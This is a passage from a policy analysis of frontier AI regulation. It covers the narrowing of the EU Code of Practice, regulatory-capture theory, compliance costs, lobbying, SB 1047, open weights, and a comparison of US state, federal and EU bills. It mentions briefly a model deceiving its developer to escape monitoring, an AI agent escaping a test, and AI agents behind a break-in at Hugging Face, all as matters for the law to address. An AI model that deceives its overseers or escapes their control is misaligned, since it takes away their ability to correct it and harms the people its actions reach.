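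The drafters also argued from the Act's text, which ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They concluded that a risk must result from such capabilities to count as systemic. Discrimination seemed to fail this test because older, weaker models can discriminate too. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the politicians who negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to reject the drafters' reading. CDT points out that some discrimination would pass even the narrow test. In one study, larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

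Child-protection and human-rights groups joined the protest by signing CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), an open letter to the Commission. The Future Society, a non-profit that also works on catastrophic risks, signed too, so its concern about catastrophe did not stop it from defending the longer list. According to the letter, the drafters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using an approach many companies had already adopted. The groups replied that almost none of those companies' frameworks dealt meaningfully with human rights or child abuse material.

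The final code of July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks. It also required developers to look for other systemic risks, such as those to privacy or from discrimination, but let them judge whether their own models posed such risks. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models and not to the AI systems built from them, so the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems became more important. The EU has since postponed the main ones, including those for hiring, until December 2027. The drafters could not have known about that delay, but it means that one of the laws they relied on to address present harms does not yet do so. The EU's ban on AI tools for making intimate images and child abuse material took effect sooner, in December 2026.

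This history shows that present harms can lose their place in a rule while catastrophic ones remain, but it does not show that fear of catastrophe was the cause. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame corporate pressure, and report that a participant at a workshop on the drafting said Europe would miss out on innovation unless it asked less of AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the code's chairs, had led an international report that called biased output and abusive imagery well-established harms, so the drafters probably did not think these harms were imaginary.

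Talk of catastrophe may have had an indirect effect by shaping the company frameworks that the drafters used as a model. When the drafters wanted a shorter list, the risks already in those frameworks were the easiest to keep. But if companies had never adopted such frameworks, the pressure to shorten the list might have produced an even shorter one, rather than one that included discrimination. Politics also explains the British and American AI institutes' decisions to drop work on bias in 2025 at least as well as talk of catastrophe does.

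### Proposals to combine the agendas

Tokson and colleagues think the same oversight of design, training and use can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. They also argue that combining the two agendas helps politically. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new dangers, which is easier than passing a new one. Fear of catastrophe can also attract money and support from people who do not normally care about privacy or discrimination.

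The article appeared in 2024, and the Code of Practice has since exposed a weakness in its political case. Companies can accept the parts of a broad law that suit them and resist the others, so support for the law does not guarantee that every part will survive. This weakness does not refute the article's practical argument. Inspectors who already have access to a model and its training records can check for both dangerous knowledge and bias with less effort than two agencies that must each negotiate access.

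Researchers have proposed ways of doing this. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model could pass only by both resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards and treating different groups fairly, so a developer could not pass by improving one at the expense of the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic studies of how the safeguards each field prefers affect one another, and of who suffers when those safeguards conflict. They do not think the fields should merge, because some disagreements between the fields are about values and separate communities can pursue different ideas.

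Making institutions more resilient also serves both agendas, because it protects against harms from different causes. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped a test. An appeals office that can quickly correct a wrong decision helps people whatever kind of software made it. But resilience helps least against the irreversible harms that most worry the catastrophe camp, such as extinction. It also takes time to build, and if Amodei is right about how fast AI is accelerating, companies may build much more dangerous systems before hospitals, courts and agencies have changed.

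### Where the agendas still compete

Regulators working on catastrophic risks and those working on present harms will inevitably compete for some staff, because both need engineers who can test large models, and these engineers are scarce. Other staff are harder to move between the two. A microbiologist who checks whether a model could help make a pathogen cannot usefully swap jobs with an expert in discrimination law who works on lending cases. Creating a team to test for weapons risks therefore need not take many people from an equality regulator, unless the government cuts the regulator's budget to pay for the team.

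Testing time before a release is also limited. The US order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days' early access and covers only hacking ability. If officials also had to test for bias and effects on children in the same period, they would need more staff or have to test less thoroughly. They could test for irreversible harms first and continue with the other tests after release. Delaying those tests is reasonable for errors that a developer can fix with an update, but it leaves the first people affected without protection.

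Legislators' time is harder to divide. A bill about frontier models directly affects a handful of companies, but if its sponsors add rules on hiring and lending, banks and employers across the country have a reason to oppose it. Before Colorado's broad law on AI discrimination took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower one. Separate bills keep a dispute about hiring from holding up a requirement to test models for weapons risks. But they also allow legislators to pass one bill, say they have dealt with AI, and leave the other for years.

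## Do frontier safety rules protect the largest companies?

Critics of frontier safety rules often object that the rules would protect the companies they regulate. Some claim that large AI developers ask for regulation in order to keep rivals out, while others claim only that it will have this effect, whatever the developers intend. A company can sincerely want a rule that happens to hurt its competitors, so evidence about motives is not enough to show whether regulation will keep rivals out.

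### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The theory behind the objection comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. Unlike companies, governments can compel people. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its product or fix prices.

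Stigler thought most industries would rather have protection from newcomers than money. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A $2.5 billion cash subsidy would have been worth as much to the refiners, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner it attracted. Airlines were protected too, because the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed them, had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

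Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now treat it as the origin of the idea. They also credit it with undermining the belief that regulation arises only to serve the public. An assessment on the competition-policy site ProMarket argues that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" is too strong. Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

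Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, and he did not claim that the largest companies always win. The oil import quotas support this view, since they let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers fit this pattern.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory. A rule can improve health or safety and still favour big companies, even if nobody has captured the regulator, because big companies can bear its costs more easily. Peltzman's examples are the tests the US requires for new drugs and the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on bank safety.

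In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the FTC, explained how rules that serve private interests win public support. He recalled reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and finding that some companies feared losing costly rules. He compared them to the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they shut down legal competitors for a day.

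Yandle's story explains why a rule passes, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good. Closing the bars on Sunday would have the same effect on public health whether or not bootleggers supported it.

### The critics of AI licensing

In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz applied Yandle's idea to AI in an essay. His Baptists were people who believed that AI might destroy humanity, and his bootleggers were executives who wanted the government to shield them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually get what they want even when the Baptists are right. He cited the Dodd-Frank banking law, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew much larger.

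Peltzman also blames Dodd-Frank's costs for the disappearance of many small banks, but the law can explain only part of the decline. The number of US commercial banks had already fallen by more than half between 1984 and 2010. Andreessen's argument also applies to his own side, because some people sincerely believe that open technology is safer, and investors in AI start-ups profit when legislators agree with them.

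Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical case against licences the same month. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that licences would not stop people who ignored them, because training a model to any given level of ability soon becomes cheap. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of early 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. On this argument, licensing would delay such people by a few years at most, while leaving the best models to a handful of companies.

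They also thought this concentration could make AI less safe. If thousands of applications run on one model, attackers who find a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a person it misjudges may not get an interview anywhere.

The cost of building the best models has risen rather than fallen since 2023, into the billions of dollars, so requiring a licence only for frontier models would affect few companies that could otherwise afford to build one. But Kapoor and Narayanan were right that others would catch up quickly, since the best open-weight models are only three months behind the best closed ones.

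*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that make an industry prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few companies. AI has all three. These features help companies influence the rules, but companies can use that influence to weaken rules as well as to keep out rivals.

According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. Its greater concern is that industries AI threatens, such as health care, education and law, will put pressure on the regulator too. Stigler had found a precedent from the early 1930s, when railways used state law against the new trucking industry. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of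 cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

### What compliance costs

Suppose a safety law costs each AI developer it covers $5 million a year for staff, tests and audits. The table uses illustrative figures to show that cost as a share of revenue, first for a law that covers everyone and then for one that exempts companies earning less than $500 million.

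| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | None |
| $499 million | 1% | None |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Without an exemption, the law costs the company earning $500 million a hundred times more, as a share of revenue, than the one earning $50 billion, and it might put the smallest company out of business. The exemption removes the worst of this, but a company that increases its revenue from $499 million to $500 million then gains $1 million in sales and takes on $5 million in costs. Legislators can soften this jump by phasing in the duties.

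Delays may matter more than the money spent on compliance. A start-up that spends $100 million a month and has only one model to sell would spend $100 million waiting 30 days for approval, as much as 20 years of the compliance costs in the table. A large company would dislike the delay too, but it could keep selling its existing products.

Most published estimates of the cost of complying with actual laws concern ordinary AI products. A 2021 study for the European Commission, which was then drafting the AI Act, estimated that a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI. That is 10% to 17% of annual revenue for a firm earning €2 million, but a negligible share of Google's. California's privacy agency first estimated that its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses $3.5 billion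 in the first year. It cut the estimate to about $1.2 billion in 2025 after narrowing the rules, which suggests that a law's cost can depend heavily on its scope.

These estimates have little bearing on frontier developers, whose costs are already much higher. Amodei expected training a frontier model to cost at least $5 billion by 2026. A company that can raise that much can raise another $5 million, or 0.1% more, for safety tests. The fixed-cost argument is therefore weak against rules that cover only the frontier, though it is strong against broad rules on AI products.

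### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

The best-measured precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained most.

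By the end of 2018, both figures had returned to their earlier levels across the whole market. The effect lasted longer in advertising, which regulators had criticised most. Concentration there first rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year. Johnson and colleagues trust the early figures more than the later ones, because the market was already growing and other changes could have affected it over several months. Regulators fined nobody in this market until late 2020, which may be why many websites went back to their old suppliers.

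Other research is mixed. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier studies, cites work in which technology giants gained market share in advertising and analytics while smaller companies became less able to compete. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the same few tracking companies were about as common in Android apps sold in the UK as they had been before the law.

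The GDPR covers companies of almost every size, whereas most frontier proposals exempt small ones. The increase in concentration under the GDPR may also have occurred because websites risked fines themselves and saw a well-known supplier as the safer choice. Most frontier rules put the duties on developers, so their customers have less reason to worry about fines.

The GDPR is a better guide to laws that make customers responsible for the AI they use. A bank that could be fined for a biased hiring tool might choose Microsoft's over a start-up's, even if the start-up's were fairer, because the choice would be easier to defend. Harms-focused rules for deployers could therefore protect the largest companies more than frontier rules would.

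### What AI companies lobby for

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society about how the industry influences US policy. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that companies set the agenda, for example by promoting their own safety policies as the model for a law. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

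Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted it. One said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. The other said that developers had not yet made enough money from AI to want a protected market, which is no longer true. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that complying costs them little and their competitors have to catch up.

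The study is small, and the experts were describing a debate at a time when the United States had hardly any AI rules to capture. Most of them did not think capture had happened yet. Still, the study shows that people who watched the lobbying closely worried mainly about too little regulation, while the public argument was about too much. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies' warnings about capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen's as one example.

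The industry has far more lobbyists than its critics. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose 120% in 2023, and 85% of them worked for industry. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, which in Meta's case includes much besides AI.

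The AI industry is spending heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation, and the side that wants fewer rules has more money. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz also back Leading the Future, which wants fewer rules and raised about $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

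In a newer and broader study of the industry's conduct, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they class as capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires companies to be free of it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* adds that some former policymakers now advise or work for AI companies. The count includes disputed interpretations of copyright and labour law, so it is a poor measure of influence over safety rules. But like the interviews, the study mostly describes companies resisting regulation rather than asking for more of it.

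### The test of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 tested these theories in 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Penalties would have risen with the cost of training the model, so bigger developers would have faced larger fines.

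OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed this bill, even though they could afford to comply and it would have made it harder for others to compete with them. This suggests they were not seeking regulation to keep rivals out. Anthropic asked for amendments, and legislators made many of them, including dropping a planned new regulator and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The company then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this", as the AI Now Institute recounts.

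Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, supported the bill. So did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it, although it would have applied to hardly any of the companies they funded. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that they feared for California's "innovation economy".

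Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to immense pressure from the industry, and the two explanations could both be true. Newsom's stated complaint was nearly the opposite of the capture argument, because he thought the bill left too many small developers unregulated. Rinehart objected instead that the bill probably violated the First Amendment and federal law on stored communications.

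The large companies' opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence that they did not expect to profit from it, but the bill could still have reduced competition. Suppose a rule costs a large developer $20 million a year but also drives out a rival, and the developer gains $15 million a year from the rival's customers. The developer loses $5 million a year overall, so it opposes the rule even though the rule removes a competitor.

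A company may also oppose a state bill because it hopes for a weaker federal one. Meta, as a developer of open-weight models, had its own reasons to object. Support is just as hard to interpret. Musk had warned about AI for a decade, but he was also competing with OpenAI. It is more useful to look at whom a rule covers and what it requires than at who signed letters about it.

### Open-weight models

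A rule that is easy for a company like OpenAI to follow can be impossible for an open-weight developer, because nobody can recall weights that have been downloaded. A law that required every developer to be able to shut down all copies of its model would ban open weights, even if it never mentioned them.

SB 1047 applied the shutdown duty only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. But the duty of reasonable care covered some harm from altered versions, and a developer could not know in advance how others would alter or use its model. That uncertainty worried Meta. It also worried many start-ups, which depend on open models because they cannot afford to train their own.

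The dispute returned in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Among the companies that do sell such access, Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

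Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the text of the letter and its later signatories, argues that open models create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. It concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

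Both sides can cite the break-in at Hugging Face. It showed what a capable model could do, which supports Amodei's worry about models that nobody can withdraw. But the agents responsible ran on OpenAI's closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models blocked its requests for security reasons, so it used open models on its own machines. Developers of closed models could fix that problem by giving trusted defenders special access, but the defenders would then need the developers' permission.

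Axios also observes that a company's position on open weights tends to follow from how it makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, whoever makes them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives could force it to lower its prices. OpenAI has the same interest as Anthropic but signed the letter, so revenue does not fully explain the companies' positions. Signing committed OpenAI to very little, however, because the letter does not require anyone to release a model.

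Restricting open weights would do more to entrench large companies than any reporting or testing duty. Businesses that now run a free model on their own computers would have to rent one from a few suppliers. But the case for restriction is strong for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because its release could not be undone. A narrow rule could require developers to test whether users can remove a model's safeguards, and forbid publishing the weights only if the altered model has such dangerous abilities. This rule would allow most open models to be published, but it would fail if a developer in another country published an equally dangerous one.

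### Which designs protect incumbents most

A regulator can decide whether to grant a licence by asking if a product is safe or if the market needs another company, and US aviation has used both tests. The Civil Aeronautics Board made airlines show that the public needed a new service, which let existing airlines argue that it wasn't needed. Congress ended that system after 1978, and new airlines appeared even though they still needed safety approval from the FAA. A licence for AI models is least likely to protect existing developers if the regulator may consider only safety. Letting those developers object to an applicant, or limiting the number of licences, would risk shielding them from competition.

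Safety approval can still favour large companies when it is slow and the standards are vague. Drug regulators know what a successful trial looks like, but Carpenter and Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. Without an agreed definition of a safe model, an applicant's success may depend on how many experts it can send to argue with the regulator. Clear tests, a deadline for the decision and equal access to evaluators would reduce large companies' advantage. Without equal access, a large developer could book most of the few qualified evaluators.

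Safety rules carry the greatest risk of protecting the largest companies when they require developers to control a model after its release, which open-weight developers cannot do, or when they impose fixed compliance costs on companies of every size. Liability can also favour large companies if the law requires insurance, because insurers may charge new developers more or refuse to cover them.

Rules that require incident reports and published safety plans carry the least risk of protecting the largest companies, provided they apply only to developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI. Complying costs little compared with training a model and does not delay a release. Publishing the plans may also help newcomers, who can copy methods that the leading companies paid to develop.

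High thresholds protect small companies but reduce safety somewhat, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A small developer might build a specialised biology model that is more dangerous than a much larger chatbot, and a rule based on spending would not cover it. A rule based on what the model can do would cover it, but the developer might not be able to afford the tests, though the government could pay for them.

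## What the competing bills would do

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws on the most advanced AI models, but Congress has passed none. Its main bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to committee in July 2026, and several other federal proposals are still in draft, in outline or in private negotiation. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

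Existing laws are milder than most of the proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

### The state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model they release. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

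California's statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* leaves out serious injuries, which makes the threshold sound higher than it is. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) attributes the figure of 50 to Anthropic, but California had enacted it a year before Anthropic's draft leaked.

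SB 53 requires developers to report losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights, only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. A foreign spy agency could therefore steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report the theft to California under this rule. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the developer may have to report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

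California also cannot reject a weak safety plan or block a model under SB 53. It can punish a company for breaking its promises, so a company that makes few promises runs little risk of punishment. The law's effect depends largely on how the state applies it, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

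Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. The California, New York and Illinois laws all deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

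### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards. The sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill seven weeks later, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. Trahan proposed a revision on November 19, but the July text remains the version that the House formally received.

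Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), duties increase with a developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases one. It must also tell a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, about serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and earned more than $50 million must also publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
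- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion in the same period must also hire an independent evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary.

A developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to enter a higher group. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on a model but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest group, with no duty to write a safety plan or hire an auditor. Anthropic's June framework avoided this problem by covering developers that met either test.

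The auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, and the evaluator judges whether the plan is good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical methods to licensed evaluators, who can update them as AI changes.

The company chooses and pays its evaluator, but the bill gives the evaluator reasons to be honest. The evaluator must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot withhold unfavourable findings. It can lose its licence if models it approved prove unsafe. But victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue the evaluator successfully, because they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

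Evaluators would apply a cost-benefit test. A company passes if it reduces catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass with a 4% chance of disaster, and people who fear extinction would not accept those odds. A optimistic estimate of the benefits also makes a model more likely to pass, and the company is best placed to make that estimate.

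If the evaluator finds a serious weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The evaluator then has a week to say whether that is enough. No clause requires the company to make the recommended changes, although the Under Secretary's rules could specify when it must fix a weakness. Without such rules, the government's main power is an emergency order.

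The Commerce Secretary could issue such an order against a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It could stop the company from training the model or using it internally as well as from releasing it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
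2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing.
3. The Secretary, who must show adequate evidence for the order, has 30 days from that request to hold the hearing and decide.
4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

A company can challenge a final order in court, but until then it can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, and a provisional order could last as long and end without a judge examining the evidence for it. Anthropic's draft has the opposite weakness, because a dangerous model could stay in use while a judge considered the case.

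The order's trigger may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, the chance must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. That reading would let the Secretary act against a model that gives terrorists useful advice before they have planned an attack. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

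No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would limit arbitrary action only if the government admitted that catastrophe was its reason. An administration could still restrict a model by citing an ordinary national security concern and using export controls.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. But the clause mentions only "new substantive obligations", so a state could argue that its existing law survives. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties.

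If the clause does cover existing laws, states would lose them as soon as the president signed the bill, but the federal duty to have a safety plan would begin up to a year later. The duty to hire an evaluator would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on work. An administration that never licensed an evaluator could postpone that duty forever while the states remained unable to act. Congress could close this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties began.

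### Proposals without a final text

Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. By December 2 they had turned it into a discussion draft, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, though they had not introduced a bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an act that would require safety plans, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties for violations. The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

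These powers resemble the FRONTIER Act's, but the proposal treats states differently. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections. Maloy, who represents Utah, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. A developer might then face several sets of rules, but states could still protect their residents if the federal regulator were weak.

In mid-September, when the Senate negotiations had produced no public text, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on them. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. It would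 also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests, though Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

A duty of care can become stricter without a new law. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that could have warned the crews. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A judge could likewise decide that AI companies should have run a safety test, even if none of them does. But companies might learn what the law requires only after a disaster, unless a regulator could enforce the duty earlier.

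Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October, but it would have no legal force unless Congress passed it as a bill. The AI Kill Switch Act is further along, because Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced it. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the bill would make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to stop a model to the Commerce Secretary alone, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if it passed both.

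### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers with models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document their models, give businesses that build on them the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data, though those that release their models openly are exempt from some of these duties.

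Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. For example, it gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

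The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summer's break-ins may be the first major test of these powers. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument is weaker for a model that was already on sale at the time of the incident. The exemption also cannot cover everything a developer does before release, because the Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two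 weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and they may learn this before release.

### The texts compared

The tables below compare the main texts. The FRONTIER Act entries describe the July bill, and the SAFE AI Act entries describe the November outline.

| Text and status | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | Who chooses and pays the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Size, a release, an incident causing injury | No compulsory evaluator |
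| RAISE, from January 2027 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Size, a release, an incident | No compulsory evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three groups | Size, a release, an incident | The developer, from a licensed list |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | Building frontier models, an incident | Outside review, with details to follow |
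| Senate talks, no text | Developers of the most capable models | Designing a model | In dispute |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked | Frontier developers | A release, an incident | The developer; evaluators certify themselves |
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Entering the EU market, crossing the threshold, an incident | The developer, under the voluntary code; the Commission can also test |

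| Text | Who can stop a model, and on what proof | Can the standards tighten without a new law? | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody | Slightly, as companies revise their plans | None |
| RAISE | Nobody | Partly, through the new office | None |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Duties can, but coverage cannot | Displaces state frontier rules |
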